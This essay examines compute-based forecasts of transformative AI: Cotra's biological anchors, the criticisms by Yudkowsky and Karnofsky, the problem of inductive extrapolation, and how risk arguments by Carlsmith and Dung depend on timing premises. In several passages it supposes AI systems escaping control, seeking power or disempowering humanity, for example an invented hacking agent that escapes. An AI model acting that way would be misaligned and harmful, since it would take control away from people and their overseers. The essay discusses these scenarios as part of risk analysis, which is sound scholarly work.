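Pauses like those of 2026 are only one way for a trend to end, and a record of past growth always fits more than one future. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if people examine it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if they do not and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that any emerald first examined after that date is blue.

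Extending the compute curve raises a less contrived version of this problem. Training compute has recently grown by about 3.6x a year. That rate could continue, or it could fall to 1.36x a year around 2031, roughly as it would if spending reached Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP. Both continuations fit the record so far, but by 2040 they differ by a factor of about 6,000.

If we choose the simpler curve, our choice depends partly on which terms we are used to. "Grue", for example, seems complicated only to people who start with "green" and "blue". Goodman's own answer was to trust terms that people have long used in successful predictions, but that is little help with a term like "effective compute", which forecasters have used for only a few years.

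Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no general rule determines which patterns we can extend. In his view, facts about the particular subject justify an extension. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can expect the rest to do so too, because samples of one element share a melting point. We can infer much less from a few samples of wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton does not discuss AI, but his advice to judge how risky an extrapolation is by investigating the facts behind it also applies there.

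The facts behind the compute trend are fairly well known. Chip makers keep lowering the price of computation, and investors can still multiply their spending. They can't do so for much longer, which is a reason to prefer a projection in which compute growth slows.

Researchers have no agreed explanation of why scaling laws hold or where they stop holding. A developer can reasonably rely on them for a training run ten times as large as the last one, but relying on them for a run ten billion times as large means assuming that a poorly understood cause will keep operating far outside the observed range.

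### Carrying a number from a brain to a machine

The brain comparison is riskier still, because it applies a quantity from one kind of system to another. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the difficulty the extrapolator's circle. For example, mice are a good guide to whether a drug is safe in people only if their bodies handle the drug as ours do. But to find that out, researchers seem to need the same facts about people that they hoped to learn from the mice.

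One way out is to compare only the steps at which the two species are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a mould toxin, causes liver cancer much more readily in rats than in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal is the better guide to people. They studied how each species' liver breaks down the toxin and found that people resemble rats more closely in this respect, without having to test whether it causes cancer in people. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments that does not discuss AI, develops this approach and calls it "comparative process tracing". In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott connects Steel's work to research on large language models and sees many of the problems in that research as questions about the limits of extrapolation.

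Cotra's forecast is circular in the same way. She multiplies the brain's estimated speed by ten to estimate the speed of a transformative model. To know that ten is about right, she would need to know how efficiently such a model turns computation into ability, which nobody can measure because no such model exists yet.

She turned to partial comparisons. For example, she judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program uses about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seems about as impressive. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, asks what the two are supposed to be impressive at, since they don't perform the same tasks. The comparison therefore depends on an overall impression of two very different sets of abilities.

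Cotra also compared human inventions with their natural counterparts to see how far engineers usually fall short of evolution. This approach assumes that the gap is about the same size in different fields. In the comments on a later post by Yudkowsky, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one defender of her method admits to being worried by that assumption. The commenter suggests specifying which measurements the claim covers, comparing more inventions, and checking whether the gap was also similar across fields in 1950 or 2000. Researchers could do all of this before anyone builds a transformative AI. Until they do, very little evidence supports the factor of ten.

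### Yudkowsky's case against the anchors

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) thinks no such checks would rescue the method. The essay is a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

On his account, the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the hardware. He illustrates the problem with a joke law: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could calculate a date without knowing the minimum today. Someone who put the IQ of the cleverest living person at 190 and made up a minimum of 200 would get 15 years.

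The biological anchors are meant to estimate how much computation transformative AI will need. Yudkowsky replies that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. We can see that this is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. We don't know how brains use computation or how a future AI will, and he argues that this ignorance is no reason to expect the two to need similar amounts.

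Alexander similarly imagines a Victorian scientist who wonders when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space and decides that a spaceship must be as big as the moon. Ships are doubling in length about every 18 years, so he extends that trend from the largest ship of 1858. Using a poor estimate of the moon's size, he arrives at 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. His method would be wrong even if he measured the growth of ships perfectly, because spaceflight does not depend on a ship's length.

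In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers the point about energy. He says he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had got steadily better as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and had begun to recognise images and speech as it came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power, and if there were no better measure. In Norton's terms, these facts would license the comparison. Karnofsky thinks the same conditions hold for computation.

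This is a good answer to the moon-ship analogy, since nobody had seen ships come closer to flying as they got longer. But most of the facts he lists show that more computation helps. Only the comparisons with animals bear on how much is enough, and they depend on judging a program and a bee to be equally impressive.

Yudkowsky also expects new methods to make the calculation obsolete by changing how AI uses computation, as deep learning did. When Moravec made his forecasts, chess programs searched through possible moves and needed no enormous training run. In 2007, before deep learning changed this, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 small models because nobody had a standard way to get better results from one large one.

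In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that its model already includes algorithmic progress, which halves the compute requirement every two or three years. Yudkowsky answers that at this rate, algorithms would have improved about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021, so 2006 methods could have matched any 2021 system by using 50 times as much computation. He thinks this is plainly false.

A chess experiment that Christiano describes suggests why a single rate can mislead. A team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern software, or less than a thousandth with modern hardware, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But old software can hardly reach the standard of 2015 on any amount of hardware, so software mattered more at that standard. The value of an algorithm depends on the level of performance you want, and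 a forecast of transformative AI concerns a level nobody has reached.

The dialogue also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was about thirty years away too, which could mean the date came from what sounds reasonable. The evidence for the law is mixed. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, and for a forecast made in 2020 the line predicted a gap of more than thirty years between the forecast and the arrival of AI. When he dropped forecasts of dates after 2100, the median gap was 25 years.

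### Karnofsky's reply: a bound, not a date

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms. He doubts that developers will produce transformative AI in one gigantic run of trial and error, and he grants that the report omits factors that are almost certain to matter. He still thinks it limits which probabilities a person can reasonably hold:

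| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he can sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra argues in her report that once developers can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly take that route or a cheaper one. A new method that needs less computation would then bring the date forward, and the original estimate would still be a rough latest date.

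Yudkowsky objects that this assumes the expensive route works. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thinks a route not too different from GPT's would probably work. No one has tested Yudkowsky's prediction exactly by training a model that large in the same way, but models descended from GPT-3 have improved far more than he expected. This favours Karnofsky's view, although developers also changed how they trained the models.

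In the dialogue, Yudkowsky points out a tension in his own position. If the compute-heavy route might fail, Cotra's date could be too early, so he cannot call it predictably too late on the same grounds. He concedes this. He thinks the method provides very little evidence about the date, and he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

If an anchor sets an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, it gives a latest date for its arrival, provided that supply eventually reaches that bound, while a lower bound gives an earliest date.

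| Anchor | Upper bound on the requirement? | Lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Probably, if designers' savings outweigh the cost of an environment and any luck in evolution | No |
| Neural network, long horizon | Probably, if known kinds of network can learn the necessary skills at all | No |
| Neural network, short or medium horizon | Only if feedback within seconds or hours is enough | No |
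| Genome | Only if developers can learn as economically as the anchor assumes | No |
| Lifetime | No, because developers have passed it without transformative AI | Perhaps for current methods, but not in principle |

The lifetime anchor may not be a lower bound, even though it describes a brain that already works. Yudkowsky is confident that a well-designed machine could match a person with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons can perform only about a hundred sequential steps per second, while a chip can perform a billion, and some jobs take much less computation when done in sequence. Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment that Alexander reports, explains why biology provides upper bounds instead. We will match the brain when we have as much computation as it uses, or sooner if its algorithm isn't the best possible. This assumes that researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever computation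 they have, and that performance rises smoothly with computation even when the algorithms are very different. She finds the second assumption suspicious.

So the anchors give some support to "by 2100" and almost none to "not before 2035". Carlsmith and Dung need only a latest date for their timing premises, and the bounding defence is stronger for latest dates than for earliest ones.

But Cotra concluded that her probabilities were best read as a "rough central estimate" rather than purely as bounds. She thought the calculation would tend to give dates that were too late, but she also saw several reasons it might give dates that were too early. Karnofsky made a similar adjustment. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI did not arrive by 2060, and he would normally translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof is on those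 who predict transformative AI. After such adjustments, the probabilities no longer follow from the argument about affordable routes alone.

They also worked badly as a limit on early dates. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the 2020 distribution gave less than a 10% probability to dates as early as today's median forecast. A model with a median of 2030 also exceeds Karnofsky's limit of 50% by 2036. He based that limit partly on the long-horizon anchor, under which it is hard to imagine having enough compute by 2036, and partly on judgements about training data and new paradigms. The anchor limits early dates only if long-horizon training is necessary.

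Other people's forecasts do not refute a low probability. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, someone who gave it 50% will have assigned the actual outcome about six times the probability that Cotra did, since she gave it 8%. If it does not, Cotra will have assigned the actual outcome almost twice the probability that the other person did. So far, we can say only that many forecasters have abandoned the early side of the bound but not the late side.

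Some of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. *The Facts of the Matter*, a discussion of Norton's theory, argues that the main controversies about induction concern the proper standards and aims of inference. For example, a forecast can easily meet Karnofsky's standard and fail Yudkowsky's. Karnofsky compares Cotra's report with the common assumption that transformative AI is nowhere close, and finds the report much better. Yudkowsky expects a model that can give a date like 2050 for transformative AI to also make bold predictions about the near future.

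### The dispute of 2026

By 2026 forecasters had five years of new data but still disagreed about what had gone wrong. Alexander thinks the structure of Cotra's model was sound and that most of its error came from one bad estimate, that of algorithmic progress. With better growth rates, he says, the model gives 2030, which fits current opinion. He counts this as a success for forecasting in general.

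A reply on the forum LessWrong argues that the compute requirement was always the hard part and that Cotra never knew what it was. It compares her method to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If you make five guesses and each is typically off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. But if one guess is off by a factor of ten thousand, making the other four more accurate hardly helps.

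Using six anchors does not remove this problem. Averaging helps when each measurement is a noisy reading of the same quantity. If none of the anchors has much to do with what an AI needs, their average doesn't either. According to the reply, the estimate based on nematodes was a sign that the process for choosing anchors was no longer grounded in reality.

They also disagree about whether the new method Yudkowsky predicted has arrived. Developers now let models reason at length before answering, which sped up progress from about 2024. Alexander considers this relevant but too small to count as the predicted shift. According to the reply, it is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it altered how developers turn computation into ability. Yudkowsky did not say how large the change would have to be, so the disagreement cannot be settled from the record.

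Crox's rerun is weaker evidence for the anchors than Alexander suggests, because Crox also replaced Cotra's compute requirement with a much lower one that he did not base on a brain. The 2030 date therefore comes from applying Cotra's method of comparing required and available compute to Crox's requirement.

Nor can agreement with current forecasts confirm the model. Those forecasts are opinions about an event that has not happened, and many of the people who hold them have seen the same data as Crox. The record up to 2026 also fits a wide range of requirements. Suppose supply started from Grok-3's 10^29 effective FLOP in 2025 and grew by 10.7x a year:

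| Compute requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Anchor with this median | Year in which supply reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | Short horizon | 2027 |
| 3 × 10^34 | Medium horizon | 2030 |
| 10^38 | Long horizon | 2034 |
| 10^41 | Evolution | 2037 |

A limit on spending would delay the last two. In 2026 the supply of compute is still below all four figures, so the absence of transformative AI is no reason to prefer one to another. This is Goodman's problem again, because all four requirements fit everything observed so far and differ only in what they imply about the future.

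Once the outcome is known, it is easy to find a correction to a forecast that gives the expected answer. In 2022, Alexander changed Cotra's model to assume faster algorithmic progress, slower hardware improvement, lower spending and different weights for the anchors. Some of these changes pushed the median in opposite directions, and it moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Four years later, he singled out algorithmic progress because the error in the model's estimate of it was known by then. He acknowledges that it is still hard to tell whether the anchors came close to the right value through good design or luck.

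If transformative AI arrived in 2030, that would show only that the compute available then was enough. The true requirement might have been a thousand times lower, with developers waiting for better training data or a missing idea. A model would have stronger support if it correctly predicted something that rival models did not. Cotra's projection of physical compute for 2025 was a successful prediction of this kind, but her estimate of the compute required for transformative AI has not yet had such a test.

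### Uncertainty in both directions

An error in a forecast can make its date too late as well as too early, and Cotra's error in algorithmic progress made hers later. Even so, people often treat a forecast's weaknesses as a reason to relax. They reason that everything will probably stay normal because nobody can be sure the model is right, which Alexander calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a more careful version of the mistake. A character called Humbali argues that someone who expects AI soon is concentrating probability in a few years, so admitting that they might be wrong should spread it out and move the median later. But a distribution spread widely over all of time can still be overconfident about this century. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an extremely spread-out forecast with a median 50,000 years away, which gives about a 99% chance that AI will not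 arrive in the next thousand years.

Being less sure about the compute requirement can therefore raise or lower the probability that it will be met by a given year, although particular evidence can push the probability in one direction. In the earlier invented case, the requirement was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10^27 and 10^37 FLOP, so the probability of meeting it by the year supply reaches 10^31 was 40%. If we become less sure and extend the range by five orders of magnitude at each end, the probability rises to 45%. But if developers have already passed 10^25 without producing transformative AI, we have to exclude everything below that figure, and the probability falls to 35%.

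Two commenters on Yudkowsky's later post debate the separate question of how far a weak argument should change anyone's beliefs. One considers compute-based forecasting a bad method but better than the alternatives, and thinks that even a shaky argument can justify a large change of mind in someone who started with almost no information. The other replies that if people would have produced equally shaky arguments for any date, the existence of one for a particular date is hardly evidence.

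The reply applies much better to Cotra's projection of compute supply than to her figure for the brain. If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2010, she would have projected a smaller supply, so her projection depends on the facts it is about. But her figure for the brain would have been the same whether transformative AI needs 10^28 FLOP or 10^40.

Uncertainty can also justify action without making an early date likely. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply notes that the burden of proof may differ between deciding what to believe and deciding what to do, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. Karnofsky agrees, and says he often acts as though there are only 10 to 15 years left, although his median estimate was about 40 years. This policy makes sense for someone who thinks early arrival is possible and that preparation would matter most in that case. It does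 not make a timing premise more probable, because that requires evidence about when such AI can be built.

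## The assumptions a risk argument takes on by citing these forecasts

A compute-based forecast supports a timing premise only if several other claims, called auxiliary assumptions, are also true. Similarly, a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever only if the thermometer works. Authors who cite a forecast in a sentence or two rarely state these assumptions, but their arguments still depend on them.

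How much each assumption matters depends on what an author takes from the forecast. Carlsmith uses its output, a probability for 2070. Dung uses the projected supply of compute, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use growth rates.

### Six assumptions

1. Compute is the binding constraint, so developers who can afford enough of it will soon have whatever else they need. Carlsmith needs this because the probability he cites is mostly the probability that enough compute will be affordable. Dung needs it to get from compute to AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse need it less, since they also cite trends in what models can do. It would prove false if someone trained transformative AI using no more compute than developers had been able to afford for decades, after finally finding an idea that everyone had lacked.

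2. The compute requirement lies within the projected range. In a 2021 interview, Cotra said that her estimate of the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI notes that she left another 10% for the chance that all her anchors are much too low. Anyone who cites her output accepts that range. Dung needs the requirement to be within about ten orders of magnitude of the training runs of 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse need one more leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to be enough. Their version is the easiest to test, because it fails if the leap happens and models still can't do a researcher's job.

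3. Training data and environments will be available. All three arguments need this. Cotra gave it as a reason why transformative AI might come later than her model predicts, even if developers could afford the compute and knew how to use it. A sign that it is false would be developers with chips to spare whose larger runs bring no improvement until someone builds better tasks to train on.

4. Algorithms keep improving. Cotra's probabilities and MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rates both include this. Dung depends on it less, because cheaper hardware and higher spending could provide nearly all of his ten orders of magnitude. It would be false if the compute needed to match a given model stopped falling. So far, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports, algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed.

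5. Investment continues, and no war, regulation or pause stops development. All three arguments need some version of this, and a halt that lasted beyond the stated date would show it to be false. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* states it openly, limiting its prediction of a century's progress in a decade to a path on which people "keep scaling AI without collectively agreeing to slow down". A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update points out that her report did not try to model outside events that halt AI research.

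6. The system in the forecast is the same kind of system as the dangerous one in the argument. This matters most for Carlsmith, who uses a probability of transformative AI to support a premise about APS systems. Dung and MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow only figures about compute, so they have to argue separately that scaling would produce the systems they have in mind. The assumption would fail if, for example, AI transformed the economy while systems that plan and understand power remained out of reach.

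The same commenter on Cotra's update notices a tension between two of these assumptions. If compute is the main constraint on AI, governments have an obvious way to stop AI development, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. An author who is confident that compute is the bottleneck should therefore be less confident that nobody will regulate it. Another commenter replies that people probably won't demand serious regulation until AGI has arrived, which would be too late. Both could be right, since governments may be able to control AI but fail to act in time.

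A halt also affects different premises in different arguments. Dung's timing premise is only about what people could build if they tried, so a successful ban would leave it true but falsify his next premise, that someone will build such AI. A nuclear war that ended technological progress would make the timing premise false. Dung accepts this, and suggests that readers who can't estimate the chance of such a disruption treat his whole argument as conditional on none occurring.

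### Whether the forecast is about the dangerous system

Cotra defines transformative AI by its effects, which she specified in the interview as the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She and her colleagues deliberately left everything else open, including whether one program or many would cause the change.

To make this more concrete, she estimates the cost of training a single AI model that would have this effect if people used copies of it everywhere. Such a model could be somewhat less capable than a person overall. She also thinks a collection of specialised models might transform the economy before anyone can train one that could do so alone.

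Carlsmith instead defines APS systems as those that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that plan with an understanding of what power over people would gain them. The definition does not mention economic growth. Several programs working together can count as one APS system.

Dung uses "powerful AI" to mean AI whose cognitive abilities make it superior to humans in some domains that confer significant power. He takes the domains from Carlsmith but leaves out planning and strategic awareness. This condition is much weaker than his condition for AGI, which covers virtually all cognitive capacities.

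Some invented systems show how these definitions come apart:

| System | Transformative AI? | APS system? | Powerful AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools that design drugs, chips and factories better than people do, and make the economy grow ten times faster, but do not plan | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent that hacks better than anyone, makes plans and understands power, but that one spy agency keeps to itself | No | Yes | Yes |
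| A hundred million cheap copies of a competent but unexceptional office worker, which make the economy grow ten times faster | Yes | Only if the copies together outperform the best humans | Only if the copies together are superior to humans |
| A model that writes better military plans than any general when asked, but has no objectives of its own | Not necessarily | No | Yes |

Carlsmith gives only an 80% probability to there being strong incentives to build APS systems, mainly because modular or highly specialised systems might be used for most tasks instead. If they were, a forecast of transformative AI could come true without anyone building the systems his argument is about.

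The spy agency's agent could be dangerous even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. If the agent escaped and disempowered everyone, it would count as transformative AI, because the change would be at least as large as the industrial revolution. But as Carlsmith noted, that transformation would be "the result, not the cause". If the timing premise includes AI that has already disempowered humanity, it contains part of the conclusion.

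The military planner is dangerous when a general uses it, but Carlsmith excludes systems that only generate plans without using them to pursue objectives. Dung's definition includes the planner. His fourth premise still requires some misaligned AI to *try* to disempower humanity, so leaving planning out of the definition makes his timing premise easier to satisfy but leaves more to show in support of the fourth. In a footnote, he suggests that agency is a matter of degree and might emerge as AI gets better at reasoning and long-term planning.

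To use Cotra's probability in Carlsmith's argument, we need to know how often APS systems would be feasible with and without transformative AI. Suppose transformative AI has a 65% probability by 2070. The other numbers here are invented:

- If APS systems are feasible in 90% of the cases where transformative AI arrives and 30% of the cases where it doesn't, their probability is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3, or 69%.
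- If those figures are 60% and 10%, it is 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.1, or about 43%.

So the same forecast could support a timing premise a little above 65% or well below it.

Carlsmith's first premise is only that building APS systems will be possible and financially feasible. If developers could build them but preferred specialised tools, that premise would be true and the one about incentives would be false. A reader who lowers the 65% for the first premise because tools might be enough, and then multiplies by Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, counts the same doubt twice.

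The mismatch also changes when the forecaster changes the definition. Cotra's 2022 revision moved her dates earlier partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI. For an argument like Dung's, which includes an estimate of when AGI will be possible, that part of the change is no reason to expect AGI sooner.

### Sources that depend on one another

Carlsmith lists Cotra's model, the Metaculus forecasts and a survey of experts together, which can make them look like three separate pieces of evidence. How much they should raise your confidence depends on whether they are independent. Suppose you start out 30% confident that transformative AI will arrive by 2070, then find a forecast that you think was three times as likely to appear if this is true as if it is false. That raises your confidence to 56%. A second, independent forecast of the same strength raises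 it to 79%, but if the second forecaster copied the first, you should stay at 56%.

Cotra's report came out after the survey, so the survey can't have depended on it. The Metaculus forecasters could have read her draft. The median doesn't show whether they did, but their comments under the questions might.

Evidence of dependence is much clearer elsewhere in Carlsmith's report. He draws on the work of Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, cites investigations done there by David Roodman and Tom Davidson, and thanks all three for their input. He also warns that the people he talks to most about these issues, his friends and colleagues, are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about them. Cotra in turn based her estimate of the brain's computing power on Carlsmith's study and said she was generally happy to accept his conclusions.

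Later forecasts have the same problem. Cotra's revised median of 2040 and Davidson's 2043 are close together, but each depends partly on the other. Davidson's model uses Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement. She moved to 2040 partly because his framework had convinced her, according to a passage from Alexander's blog that appears in *Ajeya Cotra*, an index page about her. (She presumably read a draft, since he published the final version in 2023.) Their agreement is some evidence, because two careful people found each other's work persuasive, but it is much weaker evidence than two separate investigations reaching the same date.

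### Forecasts that their authors have revised

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the change on 3 August in a public Effective Altruism Forum post, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Dung's 2024 paper still cites Cotra's 2020 report for its projection of compute.

In his case the omission does little harm, because an earlier date helps his argument and Cotra's main reasons for the change did not concern the projection he borrows. However, the revision also mentions considerations that favour later dates, including possible regulation and the need for massive investments. These affect the supply of compute, so an author who uses the projection should check them even if the new date suits the argument.

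Carlsmith published his report in April 2021, when Cotra's original figure was still current. In May 2022 he added a note raising his probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. Quoting the original 5% is the same mistake as quoting Cotra's original date, since both figures have been revised.

Relying on an old forecast becomes a bigger problem as time passes. By 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* said that a date centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that most of the discussion concerned dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

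### How much the timing premise changes Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith gives his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the premises before it. They cover the feasibility of APS systems, incentives to build them, the difficulty of making them safe, serious harm from power-seeking, the disempowerment of humanity, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. The last five multiply to 7.9%, so:

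| Timing premise | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 65% | 5.1% |
| 95% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 7.9% |

Moving from strong doubt about the date to near certainty makes the conclusion more than nine times as probable. Even complete certainty leaves it below 8%, so a change of mind about timing can't by itself explain Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10%. He must have become more pessimistic about a later premise or about catastrophes that his six premises don't cover. In his own sensitivity tests, low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, a much wider range than in the table.

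The table also holds the other five probabilities fixed, but they may change. Carlsmith expects it to be hard to make APS systems fully safe, but he adds that "50 years is a long time to make progress". If new compute trends convince you that such systems will be feasible by 2035, you can no longer count on most of that time. If you raise the timing premise to 95% and therefore raise the difficulty premise from 40% to 55%, the conclusion rises to 10.3% instead of 7.5%. Fast progress could also give people less experience with minor failures before they face serious ones, which would raise other premises.

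Assigning a lower probability to the timing premise can also change the probabilities of the later premises. If you think APS systems are unlikely by 2070 because governments will restrict AI, then if someone builds them anyway, the restrictions may have failed, or governments may have been confident they could manage the danger. These two cases have very different implications for the later premises.

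Carlsmith's appendix contains a small example of this dependence. In a shorter version of the argument, he omits the premise about incentives and lowers the difficulty premise from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a dangerous system is less likely to seem attractive enough to deploy.

### What the citation contributes to Dung's premise

Dung gives no probability for his timing premise, but we can divide it into parts. Leaving aside the separate question of whether AGI could disempower humanity:

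P(AGI is possible by 2100) = P(scaling suffices) × P(enough compute by 2100, given that scaling suffices) + P(another route)

Here "scaling suffices" means that some amount of scaling, however large, would produce AGI. "Another route" covers cases where scaling has not produced AGI by 2100 but a different breakthrough has. The values below are illustrative. In each row, another route succeeds in a quarter of the cases where scaling does not.

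| Scaling suffices | Enough compute, given that it does | AGI through scaling | AGI by another route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 13% | 61% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 19% | 43% |
| 30% | 80% | 24% | 19% | 43% |

Cotra's projection informs the second column. In this example, guaranteeing enough compute would raise the total from 61% to 70%. Halving the probability that scaling suffices would lower the total to 43%, and a better projection of chip prices or spending would not prevent that drop.

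The projection doesn't settle even the second column, because "enough" depends on both how much compute is available and how much is required. Dung cites Cotra for the amount available but doesn't estimate the amount required. Ten orders of magnitude would be enough if AGI needs five more than the largest runs of 2025, but not if it needs fifteen. The projection might also slightly support the term for another route, since Dung says that other approaches to AI also benefit from more compute.

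### Why a distant date needs less

A defender of Dung can reply that most of these assumptions are much easier to accept for 2100 than for 2035. Suppose AGI needs ten orders of magnitude more compute than the largest training run of 2025. The table gives the average annual growth this would take, with and without a complete halt along the way:

| Date | No halt | Five-year halt | Twenty-year halt |
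|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10x | 100x | Impossible |
| 2070 | 1.7x | 1.8x | 2.5x |
| 2100 | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.5x |

To reach the requirement by 2035, effective compute would have to keep growing at about its recent pace for the whole decade, and a five-year pause would make that date practically impossible to meet. If an argument only needs the requirement to be met by 2100, slightly faster growth in the remaining years could make up for a twenty-year ban.

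The same goes for data and algorithms. A shortage that takes researchers 15 years to solve would ruin a forecast for 2035 but hardly affect one for 2100. The choice of anchor also matters less for the later date. Karnofsky argues that we can ignore many details of Cotra's report because developers will probably reach some of its more extreme milestones this century.

This is a good reply to objections about delay, but not to objections about obstacles that never go away. If no amount of scaling would produce AGI, having until 2100 helps only by giving researchers more time to find another route. A longer period also leaves more time for something to end AI development permanently. If the chance of such an event were one in 200 each year, the cumulative chance would be about 5% by 2035 and 31% by 2100.

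A distant date also supports different actions than a near one. Cotra said that the most important question for Open Philanthropy was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance (tens of percent) of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, the organisation could fund work on the institutions and kinds of AI that were likely to matter.

If the plausible dates had been 40 to 80 years away, she would have expected more support for slow, broad efforts, such as working with high-school students or trying to influence political parties. The people to talk to would be those "whose kids might be AI researchers in 25, 30 years", rather than today's machine-learning researchers. A philosopher who defends the timing premise for 2100 therefore gives a reason to prepare, but would need the stronger assumptions behind an earlier date to show that the preparation should focus on today's companies and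 models.
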